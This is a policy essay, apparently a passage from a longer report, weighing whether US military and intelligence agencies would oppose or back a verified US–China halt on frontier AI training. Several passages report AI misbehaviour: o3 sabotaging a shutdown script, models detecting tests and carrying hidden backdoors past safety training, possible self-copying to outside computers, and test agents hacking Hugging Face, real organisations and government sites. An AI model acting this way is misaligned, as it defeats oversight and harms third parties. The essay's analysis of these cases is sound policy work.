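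Bond told the Senate that he had at first been inclined to support New START but turned against it because of what he learned from classified information. If that is true, his case counts against the sceptical view. But he also objected that the treaty forced one-sided American reductions and gave Moscow leverage over missile defence, and neither objection depended on classified information.

Boren and Cohen are better evidence that concerns about monitoring can override party loyalty. In 1988 Boren, a Democrat, and Cohen, a Republican opposing a president of his own party, together threatened to hold up a popular treaty until its inspection terms were settled. The Senate voted after the terms were settled.

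Senators can also use monitoring concerns to shape a treaty before it is signed. In November 2009, during the New START talks, Feinstein and Kyl met the negotiators in Geneva. Feinstein told the Russian ambassador, Anatoly Antonov, that she would have to assure her colleagues on the Senate floor that American intelligence could monitor the treaty. Negotiators do not always give such demands priority. In 1979 the Intelligence Committee found that negotiators had left some provisions of SALT II imprecise, partly because both governments wanted to keep their weapons programmes flexible.

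## The case that the agencies would oppose a halt on frontier AI

The wish to keep weapons programmes flexible has persisted since SALT II, and the Pentagon's AI programmes give it a similar reason to resist limits. Its leaders spent much of 2026 pressing the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and several publicly rejected calls for a slowdown when those calls grew louder in September. People who expect the agencies to oppose a halt think these officials, or their successors, would tell the Senate much the same.

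### What officials have said about slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI developers must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed calls for a slowdown. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, responded on 23 September, hours before Xi Jinping was due to arrive in the United States. Stanley accepted that any technology brings risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk. He said American companies were ahead and would stay ahead, and that the Pentagon wanted to use their commercial dominance.

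On the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place. He had also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause. Stanley's objection applies to the bill, which would stop American companies regardless of what China did, but not to an agreement that also stopped Chinese companies.

Air Force Secretary Troy Meink called AI a race that the United States cannot lose, according to a Politico report relayed by the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. He said that winning it and staying ahead was probably among the country's most important military and economic tasks. He did not say whether he would consider a halt by both sides a loss.

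The administration chose Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead its AI talks with China, though he runs neither a military nor an intelligence agency. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on 8 September, as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). He also said that American defences would not matter if China pulled away on AI, as reported in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

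On 16 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued against regulating AI before companies release it and criticised claims about human extinction that he considered extreme. But he suggested that companies could voluntarily pause some work while they studied the risks, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He evidently doesn't think every delay would be a disaster, though he would probably still dislike a treaty because it would compel companies to stop.

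The Pentagon had rejected a pause once before. In March 2023 Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many academics signed an open letter calling for powerful AI to be developed only once people were confident that its effects would be manageable. In May John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, said some people wanted to take "a knee for six months" and replied, "No. Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community." Demarest (2023), in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*, reported that Sherman feared giving up leadership in AI to China or Russia.

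Sherman served under Biden and Stanley serves under Trump, so the refusal spans two administrations. This suggests a lasting institutional interest, but only weakly, because neither president was asking for a pause and both men may have been stating government policy.

The officials who would matter most at a treaty hearing have said less. On the same day as Michael's interview, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told an Air Force conference that no factor was speeding up change as much as AI and advancing cyber capabilities, and that advantage would go to the side that could see, understand, decide and act first. *Caine Urges Joint Force to Adapt Now for Contested, Technology-Driven War* (MeriTalk) and *US military must adapt as formations will be ‘hunted’ by autonomous systems* (Stassis, 2026) both covered the speech. Caine wanted the military and its suppliers to move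 faster, but his reported remarks concern fielding weapons and don't mention a slowdown in training AI models.

CIA Director John Ratcliffe (2026) made a similar argument on 30 June in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, saying the CIA had to move fast and could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology. He also said it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He mentioned neither a pause nor a treaty, though supporters of a halt might take some encouragement from the comparison because governments have limited nuclear weapons by treaty. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, described his remarks as a tacit defence of export controls that had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models earlier that month. Those controls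 restricted who could use a model but did not stop anyone from training a better one.

In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told SpaceX employees that he would reject AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", according to Hindustan Times' *AI vs humans in battlefield*. He was objecting to restrictions that companies place on the use of their models, while a halt would restrict how capable the next models could be. The National Security Agency's view is known publicly mainly through officials defending its access to one model.

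None of these statements addresses a verified halt that would bind China as well as the United States. They show that the agencies' leaders dislike slowing down. Any prediction of how the agencies would respond to a mutual halt has to be based on that dislike and on what they would lose.

### What the Pentagon has built on AI

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War 2026). According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He also told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

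In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If Hegseth meant it that way, he was rejecting the main reason for a halt, which is to give researchers time to solve that problem. He may have meant something looser, such as a system that doesn't quite fit the task. Either way, a general who recommended stopping until AI was safer would be contradicting a written instruction from his own department.

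The strategy also gives many offices a stake in moving fast. It set up seven lead projects, and Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) explains that their leaders must demonstrate progress to senior officials every month, starting in July. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow soon after.

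Hegseth also created what he called a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he now treats obstacles in testing and contracting as operational risks, and he wants the department to have its own computing power on military bases. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could therefore subject some computing clusters on American bases to monitoring.

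The clearest sign of adoption is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models. It launched in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reported that more than 1.3 million people had used it. Stanley said in September that up to 2 million people were using it each week, whereas perhaps 80,000 people across the department had used any AI before. These are the Pentagon's own figures, and they count users rather than results. A Pentagon official gave anecdotes of work that had taken months and now took days.

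In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and said the agreements would help establish an "AI-first fighting force". These companies would have much to lose from a halt, since several of them train frontier models and others sell the chips and computing power used to train them. They could add their own lobbying to any military objection.

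The CIA has also been trying to speed up its purchasing. Ratcliffe said the agency used to take up to two years to buy a new piece of technology and at least nine more months to assess its security. It now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and it made nearly 400 in half a year.

The Pentagon has not built up its ability to test AI at the same rate. Hegseth cut the staff of its independent testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, according to War on the Rocks. The same article argues that the Pentagon has nobody who can independently evaluate generative AI at the scale it needs. When judging a halt, the chiefs would hear about the benefits of AI from millions of users and seven project leaders, and about its dangers from a much smaller group of testers.

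### The NSA's need for Mythos

The Pentagon's attempt to do without a frontier model is the best evidence of what such a model is worth to an intelligence agency. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the dispute in detail.

Anthropic was the first company to deploy frontier models on classified government networks. In February 2026, Amodei told Hegseth that the company needed assurances that the military would not use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons without human control. Hegseth replied that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses its missiles. When Amodei refused to back down, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and banned its products.

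About two months later Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Pentagon had just barred itself from using what might be the most powerful cyberweapon yet made, and a former official said that "panic set in."

Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's own systems. The administration let the agency keep using versions of the model on an "experimental" basis to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A recently departed senior official said shutting off Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament", the phrase Stanley later used about a slowdown.

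The wider ban went less smoothly. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic products from weapons and control systems by 1 September, but within a month it said they could disregard the order for now. Pentagon officials insist that the ban itself is absolute and that they have replaced Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, in almost all the military systems that used it.

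Hegseth was angry enough with Anthropic to apply a designation meant for foreign adversaries, yet the government still made an exception for the NSA. Those who expect the agencies to oppose a halt therefore have a strong argument that if the agencies could not give up one company's model during a quarrel, they would fight much harder against a treaty that stopped every company from making a better one. The Pentagon replaced Claude with rival frontier models, but under a halt it would have no newer rival to switch to.

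The inference has limits, however. The NSA was defending its use of an existing model, and the halt Scher and colleagues propose would let it keep running Mythos. The Pentagon also accepted the loss of a leading supplier in a dispute over who controls military technology, so its leaders will sometimes give up capability for something they value more. Hegseth held that government officials, not corporate executives, should decide how the military uses its tools. A treaty negotiated by the president and approved by the Senate would satisfy that principle, even if he objected to it on other grounds.

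### Which programmes a halt would affect

A halt would affect some military AI programmes much more than others. The Pentagon's overall budget is a poor guide to how much is at stake, because most of it has nothing to do with training AI models. According to the Brennan Center, that budget reached $1 trillion for fiscal year 2026, more than 13 per cent above the year before. The Cipher Brief reports that funding did not follow the ambitious January strategy.

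Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth $200 million. A SpaceX contract tied to Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, was worth $4.16 billion, about twenty times as much. Golden Dome will use AI heavily, but its cost also includes physical equipment, so the whole sum shouldn't be counted as spending that a halt would threaten.

Drones and other autonomous systems would be among the least affected by a halt. Caine described Ukrainian drones that use computer vision to keep flying towards a target after losing GPS or their communications link. He also described the rescue of an Apache helicopter's two-person crew near Oman in June, in which American forces used AI-enabled unmanned vessels to recover downed service members for the first time. Neither example suggests that the military was waiting for a more capable general-purpose model. The draft treaty does not restrict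 specialised systems, so this kind of work could continue.

Hegseth is also planning a new command for autonomous and robotic systems, led by a four-star officer, according to cash.ch's *Hegseth*. Its commander would probably become an influential witness on military AI. He would have strong reason to defend drones, but much less reason to care whether OpenAI could train a larger model, unless he expected such models to plan and direct drone operations.

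Frontier models are also hard to use on the battlefield. Most military AI works only with a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut. The Cipher Brief notes that OpenAI's models are available to the Pentagon only through the cloud, so the military can't build them into weapons or field equipment. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted there, argues that the United States needs AI designed for war from the start, because AI used in war has to cope with deception, missing data and broken communications. If he is right, a halt would not cover some of the most useful military work.

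Office work on GenAI.mil falls in between. Staff could keep using today's models to draft documents and search records, but much better models would no longer replace them. The Pentagon does care about new releases. An official told the New York Times that the department had integrated one version of Gemini within four days of its commercial launch. Still, a general would find it hard to argue to senators that doing paperwork more slowly than newer models would allow endangers the country.

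The case for needing ever more capable general models is strongest in cyber operations and intelligence analysis. A model that finds software flaws gives an advantage to whichever side finds them first, and a better model may find flaws that Mythos misses. The NSA would have a specific and serious military objection to a halt, because China might get a successor to Mythos when the United States does not.

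The draft's research limits could also reach beyond frontier models. Restrictions on more efficient AI chips might slow improvements to drone processors, and the cap on further training of existing models could prevent some larger efforts to adapt them for military use. The Pentagon would probably seek exemptions for both before it considered supporting a treaty.

### The argument that China would cheat

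The fullest strategic case against an agreement comes from outside the government. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg oppose AI arms control in general. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, the think tank that published the paper in July, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies.

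Dodge and Hochberg's central claim is that American companies would mostly obey a limit on AI, because the United States and its allies enforce treaties at home, while in China the Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it. They think Beijing favours AI agreements for this reason, and they cite its record on trade deals, where they say it has taken the benefits while blocking enforcement. They compare this with German behaviour under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet behaviour under nuclear treaties.

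They also argue that the side that is behind gains the most from a limit. China trails in frontier models and in the hardware to run them, so it would benefit if it could slow everyone else while speeding up its own work. The American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published in March, gives this argument some support. In it, the agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI and said it aims to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030.

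Dodge and Hochberg argue that even willing governments would have trouble writing a limit that anyone could check. Arms control usually works by counting and capping weapons. But a single AI model can write a legal brief and then help design a protein, with no change that an inspector could see. They conclude that computing time, model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and engineering talent can't be inspected or capped.

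Dodge and Hochberg would rather use strict controls to deny China chips, cloud access, software and expertise while American companies advance as quickly as possible. The United States and its allies control much of the equipment for making advanced chips, and Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that this advantage will last between five and ten years.

Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section of the paper that contains most of the argument about inspection, according to the authors' closing note. The authors edited the section, and one of them developed its ideas in conversation with the model. AI drafting doesn't make an argument worse, but the section's facts are worth checking against the sources it cites.

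One of those facts fits poorly with their conclusion. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a sign that AI is starting to act in its own defence and that controlling its spread is very important. Supporters of a halt cite the same sort of evidence but conclude that the United States should stop building such systems too. Dodge and Hochberg barely discuss the possibility that the American models are the danger.

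### Whether cheating would defeat a halt

In 1963, the Joint Chiefs backed a nuclear test ban treaty even though they expected the Soviets to break it, because they thought secret Soviet tests would make little difference to the military balance. To apply the same standard to a halt on frontier AI, the agencies would have to estimate how much China could gain from cheating. Dodge and Hochberg do not attempt this estimate.

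Cheating on an AI halt could well be more dangerous than cheating on the 1963 test ban treaty. Hiding an AI model would reduce its value less than hiding a missile does. Its owner could test it on private computers and use it to break into foreign networks, and the victims might never learn that an AI had found the flaw. An NSA official who had seen Mythos at work would have good reason to think that a single secret successor could matter a great deal.

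How likely the United States would be to discover the training of such a model is a separate question, but Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal depends on part of the answer. To keep advanced chips from China, the United States has to know where they go. Tracking them well enough to do that would also help it monitor a halt, and without such tracking their preferred policy would be hard to enforce too. They give several examples of leaks: Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.

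A halt needs better chip tracking than export controls do, though. Export controls that miss a tenth of the chips can still slow China down, but a halt might fail if that tenth ended up in one hidden data centre. Dodge and Hochberg could therefore consistently accept export controls with gaps in tracking and reject a treaty with the same gaps.

Their historical examples raise a problem that better monitoring would not solve. They say other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond. An intelligence agency could detect a prohibited training run in China, but a president could still decide that a confrontation was too dangerous. The Joint Chiefs would have to say whether the draft treaty's threats of sabotage and military strikes were credible against a nuclear power.

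The chiefs would also want to know how quickly the United States could leave. Ninety days' notice satisfied them in 1963, but the draft AI treaty requires a year. A country that caught its rival cheating would also have to give up the use of its large clusters before it could respond. On the chiefs' old criteria, these withdrawal terms are probably the easiest part of the draft to reject, and they are also among the easiest for negotiators to change.

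### The American lead under a mutual halt

Officials who say a slowdown would end the US lead usually assume that China would keep going. Many in the administration believe the lead is about six months, in which case the United States would lose it by stopping alone for that long. Under a mutual halt, China could not legally train the models it needed to catch up, while the United States could keep using its better existing models. The United States would keep its lead in general-purpose models for as long as both sides complied.

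Nobody knows exactly how big that lead is. Estimates in The Cipher Brief range from three months to about seven, and a security specialist it quotes points out that China also runs models it hasn't released. If one of those is much better than the public ones, a halt would preserve less of an advantage than American officials think.

A better military objection than the loss of the lead in models is that a halt would stop the competition where the United States is clearly ahead and let it continue where China might be stronger, such as in building drones in large numbers. This objection holds even if China complies fully. Estes argues that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever puts them to use faster and connects them better to military data and command systems. Armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so a few months' difference in model quality may mean little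 on the battlefield. China can also direct its civilian AI companies to work with its military more easily than Washington can direct its own.

The same facts could also lead him to the opposite conclusion. If adoption matters more than the next model, a halt would give the Pentagon time to put the models it already has to use, and would do less harm than Stanley or Meink implies. The agencies can't easily claim both that a six-month lead in models is decisive and that how quickly armies use them matters more.

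Bessent's position is the most open to change because he gave a reason for it. He said the United States can't pause because China won't. The Center for American Progress, which wants the two countries to discuss slowing down, notes that Chinese cooperation could remove this objection, but allows that the American position might not change. In May Bessent had said that talks with China on AI were possible only "because we are in the lead". Anyone who believes that has reason both to keep the lead and to negotiate before losing it.

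Some signs suggest that China might be willing to talk. Evan Medeiros, a Georgetown professor who worked on the National Security Council, told the New York Times that Beijing seems more interested in arms control for AI than for nuclear weapons or missile defence. He thinks Chinese officials believe the United States is ahead in AI capability. Dodge and Hochberg would agree that this belief motivates Beijing, and they regard that motive as the reason for the United States to refuse.

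They see a mutual halt as unilateral in practice, because they expect only the United States to obey it. An official who shares their view of China could call a negotiated halt "unilateral disarmament" and mean it literally, but Stanley has not said whether he shares it. If he and Bessent object only to the United States stopping alone, they could support a halt that China had verifiably joined and still be consistent with what they said in September. Meink would find it harder to support one consistently, because he wants the United States to win.

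## The case that the agencies could support a halt

The case for agency support rests mainly on the argument that winning the AI race helps the armed forces only if the winner can control what it builds. If it can't, an American superintelligence would endanger American troops as much as a Chinese one would, and a treaty that stopped both countries would protect those troops. A former Pentagon official and a Washington think tank have made the fullest versions of this argument, though neither proposes a halt.

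### A threat whoever builds it

Mark Beall worked at the Pentagon during Trump's first term. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to technologists and policymakers in Washington, he said that the United States was running two races and confusing them. One is the contest with China for economic and military supremacy, which he wants the United States to win. The other is the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task, and then superintelligence. He thinks nobody can win that race in the usual sense, because "no army can defeat" a superintelligence that has escaped human control.

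Beall claims that nobody yet knows how to build advanced AI that people can reliably steer. He says such a system might be able to design new biological weapons, run cyberattacks that adapt as they spread, and kill a country's leaders overnight with thousands of drones. He then asks his audience to imagine a system with these abilities that pursues goals nobody gave it and resists being shut down. A military planner who accepted all this would have to treat the system as a hostile power, almost regardless of which country had trained it.

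Beall also has an argument for people who doubt that an AI would ever escape. A government that expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage may decide to attack first. He mentions bombing data centres, a war over Taiwan's chip factories, the assassination of leading researchers and cyberattacks that corrupt training runs. Officers are used to judging risks like these, so they may find this argument easier to endorse than one about machines with goals of their own. Scher and colleagues likewise expect some people to support a halt for reasons unrelated to loss of control. But their draft would allow strikes on violators as a last resort, so it would not remove the danger of war over AI.

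Beall says the United States probably needs a "grand bargain" with China and a treaty on AGI, and that Trump may be uniquely placed to negotiate one. He doesn't say what the treaty would prohibit. In the same talk he asks for tighter export controls, faster work on Golden Dome and an end to the bureaucratic barriers that keep AI from American troops. A serving general could repeat most of this without contradicting Hegseth's orders to adopt AI quickly, so Beall's position is more useful to supporters of a halt than a plain demand to stop.

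### What the chiefs would have to compare

In 1963, the Joint Chiefs wanted to know whether Soviet cheating on the test ban could seriously harm the military balance. Beall's argument complicates that question for an AI treaty. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a government that secretly builds one gains nothing and endangers itself, so a government that believes this has less reason to cheat. But one successful violation could then be worse than any number of secret nuclear tests.

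A simple calculation shows what the choice between a race and a halt depends on. Suppose the first superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, whoever builds it. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about that level. Suppose also that a race is certain to produce a superintelligence, and that the United States has an 80 per cent chance of building it first. Under a halt, only a secret Chinese project could build one. All the figures except the 10 per cent are invented for illustration.

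| Outcome | Race | Halt, 20% chance of a secret Chinese success | Halt, 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence escapes control | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| China controls it | 18% | 18% | 36% |
| The United States controls it | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody builds it | 0% | 80% | 60% |

A chief who considered losing control and Chinese control equally bad, and gave no weight to the benefits of American control, would face a 28 per cent chance of disaster in a race. He should prefer the halt if the chance of secret Chinese success during a halt were 20 per cent, and the race if it were 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, he would favour the halt only if he thought losing control was more than three times as bad as Chinese control. If he also valued the 72 per cent chance of an American superintelligence, he would need still better odds to favour the halt.

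The loss-of-control argument changes how much cheating the chiefs might tolerate, though it can't replace an intelligence judgement about cheating. Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control because they expect China to cheat, but someone who thought AI escaping human control was much worse than Chinese control could accept a fair amount of cheating and still want the treaty.

### When better models are harder to trust

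Beall supports his claim about escape mostly by citing the scientists and company leaders who fear it. An officer would also want to know how a machine that had passed its tests could turn against its users. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives one answer for defence readers in *Off Target*, a working paper published in March 2026.

The armed forces already know that faulty software can be deadly. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three people. Engineers can trace such a fault through the rules in ordinary software, but not in a frontier model, which learns its behaviour from data and stores it in up to trillions of numbers.

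A misaligned system adds to this problem because it competently pursues the wrong goal. CNAS describes an AI that researchers trained to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so the AI learned to go right rather than to find the coin, and nobody could tell until the researchers moved the coin. A more capable AI with the same goal would only have reached the wrong place more efficiently. A targeting system could similarly learn the wrong goal, do well in exercises and fail in a war, where the enemy deliberately creates conditions that the system has never encountered.

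More testing may not reveal the fault. On some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. It misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion. In another experiment, Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour.

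Military work makes alignment harder still. Companies usually train models to be honest and harmless, but the armed forces need a model that can keep secrets, deceive an enemy and assist in the use of force, and that does so only when someone with authority orders it. CNAS is also concerned that a model with strong hacking skills could copy itself to outside computers, where its operators could no longer easily change it or shut it down. It thinks national security agencies may face this problem first because they are the most likely to use the best offensive cyber models. The NSA might therefore be the first agency to need a halt, even though it would also have the most to lose from one.

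Hegseth's AI strategy tells commanders to accept "imperfect alignment" but doesn't define the term. CNAS found that the lexicon of the Pentagon's AI office defines alignment as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values. That definition is closer to what researchers mean by alignment than to how well a model fits its task, though Hegseth may not have had it in mind.

CNAS expects trust in AI models to replace the models' ability as the main limit on what the military can do with them. If CNAS is right, the military would lose less under a halt than it seems to, because it couldn't safely give important work to the models the halt prevented. CNAS does not draw this conclusion. It calls the urgency of current policy appropriate and wants the agencies to hire alignment specialists, pay for research and run exercises in which a team plays a model working against its operators.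 It also advises them to buy from at least two developers, which assumes that companies will keep competing.

Recent models give some support to CNAS's approach. After two models with a marked tendency to cheat on tasks, OpenAI and Anthropic released more capable ones that misbehaved less. If developers can keep doing that, the Pentagon has a reason to wait for better models instead of preventing them. Supporters of a halt reply that the improvement could stop at the level of capability where failure is irreversible, and that nobody can reliably predict which level that is.

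### What officers have said

At a conference in Tampa in May, Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, gave the most prominent warning by a serving officer. He said troops had to be very careful about how they used AI in "the delivery of lethality", according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). He said he could imagine AI choosing targets one day, but people would first need confidence that it would direct violence only where they intended.

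Bradley's caution is compatible with opposing a halt, because he was describing a condition for using AI weapons and a better model might meet it sooner. His colleagues would also expect such caution. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told AP that the US military is often more careful with new technology than the public realizes, because commanders want their missions to succeed without hitting their own side or the wrong people. Asked about Bradley's remarks, a Pentagon official said the department was trying to build tools that help troops find and strike targets faster.

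Bradley's remarks show that an officer in a senior command can discuss the dangers of AI publicly while Hegseth is pressing for speed. A chief who wanted to support a halt would have to go much further and doubt the underlying technology, not just a weapon that uses it.

In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* that a special operations leader had also warned that enemies' use of AI for deception raised the chances of a large conflict. A commander worried about forged orders or faked video would probably ask for better ways to detect them. A ban on training more capable models would leave existing forgery tools in use.

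Retired officers have come much closer than Bradley to supporting a halt. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. Press reports named Admiral Mullen among the signatories. Mullen had testified for New START as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and a former chairman would be a valuable witness.

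But Mullen left office in 2011 and has no say in the Pentagon's position. His signature also doesn't commit him to a particular treaty. He could want superintelligence prohibited and still think that a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations was too low, or that a year's notice of withdrawal was too long. In the 1999 test ban debate, former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs supported each side, and opponents of a halt could easily find some to support theirs.

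### The committee Congress ordered

The serving military may soon have to put a view on record. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation law, ordered the defence secretary to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it. Its members also include the second-ranking officers of every service and the Pentagon's AI chief, so nearly all the staffs that would prepare the chiefs' testimony on a halt are represented.

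The law requires the committee to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). The committee must also forecast how such systems could develop, study what adversaries are doing and consider how people could override AI in military operations. An earlier bill called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Congress took AGI out of the name but kept it among the committee's duties.

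None of these duties refers to an international agreement or a limit on development. The law presupposes that the Pentagon will adopt advanced AI and directs the committee to study how to manage the risks. It also tells the committee to develop defensive "counter-artificial intelligence strategies" against adversaries. Because the committee has to study risk mitigation and the possible paths to AGI, it could still conclude that some systems would be too dangerous for anyone to build, although the law does not require it to address that question.

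The committee may not have done much yet. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set it up or that it had met. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the committee may have been working in private. But Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required only quarterly meetings. Basumallik and colleagues fear that its senior members will delegate the work to subordinates, who will write a report that satisfies Congress and postpones the difficult disagreements.

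The report is due on 31 January 2027, within days of the one from Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. If the Pentagon reports that it doesn't know how to keep control of an AGI, supporters of a halt could quote that official admission at a hearing.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has taken the most visible interest in the committee. In March he wrote to Hegseth about the committee's significance for competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Axios (2026) reported that he also cited predictions in the letter that AI might soon match or surpass people at AI research itself. In June he urged the administration to consider, in its voluntary testing, the possibility that AI might come to improve itself without human help (Bloomberg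 Government, *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says*, 2026).

In a letter of 14 May prompted by Mythos, Banks (2026) asked which AI policies the United States would want for its own security and should therefore raise with China "even if we knew they would cheat". Stricter security at AI companies might be one example. Most senators would not include a halt, because they would see an American halt without a Chinese one as surrender. But someone who believed that the next American model might escape would have a reason to stop training it whatever China did. Banks has not said that he believes this, but officials who took up his question could identify dangers that American models pose to Americans, which the argument about China usually leaves out.

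### The Trump–Xi understanding

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent described their unwritten understanding on CNBC on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. With no written text, the public meaning of the understanding depends heavily on his account.

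The word "major" is vague. It might not cover a drone strike on one vehicle, and a person who approves a machine's list of 500 targets in an hour is in some sense involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He said people had not yet worked out concrete scenarios in which AI errors could start or widen a war, and he wants them to do so.

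The Trump–Xi understanding also requires little of the Pentagon, and American commanders could probably follow it without changing their plans. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't require a person to control each shot, and the Pentagon can waive its review process for an urgent military need.

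The agreement on human control of weapons is some evidence that Washington and Beijing can restrain military AI while they compete over it. Trump accepted a mutual limit although he opposes regulation, and Bessent presented it as one of the trip's main achievements. But Bessent said it would not affect the competition, and that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He sees human control of weapons as a separate matter from slowing AI development, and a treaty to halt training would have to overcome that distinction.

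### What followed the 2026 incidents

Several incidents in 2026 made loss of control less hypothetical. In July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack and that they seemed mainly to want to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. One of the models was Mythos 5, from the family the NSA had insisted on keeping. In September, the Associated Press reported, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites.

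These agents were being tested or trained, not used in the field. They did not take over anything important, and companies found and disclosed what had happened. Still, capable systems attacked outside targets without authorisation, and some of them did it together. A security official can learn from that without accepting any theory about superintelligence.

Senior officials didn't publicly move towards supporting a halt. In September, after the reports on Hugging Face had appeared, Bessent, Michael and Stanley all argued against a compulsory stop. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) linked the timing of the Super Intelligence Force to incidents that included AI agents trying to hack into federal databases. Those incidents may not have caused the announcement, since Trump was also facing broader calls for regulation.

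The force's reported tasks suggest that the government prefers to make continued AI development safer. Its charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force, which includes Hegseth, must also report on standards for advanced models and on the consequences of too much regulation. Days earlier, company leaders had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, also aimed at safer development, that promised "four layers of controls and audits", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported.

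MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority he would have or whether he would review the most advanced models. Clayton had told senators at his confirmation hearing that when something is "both an opportunity and a threat, you better get your arms around it". He could use that argument to defend either a halt or a larger budget for testing.

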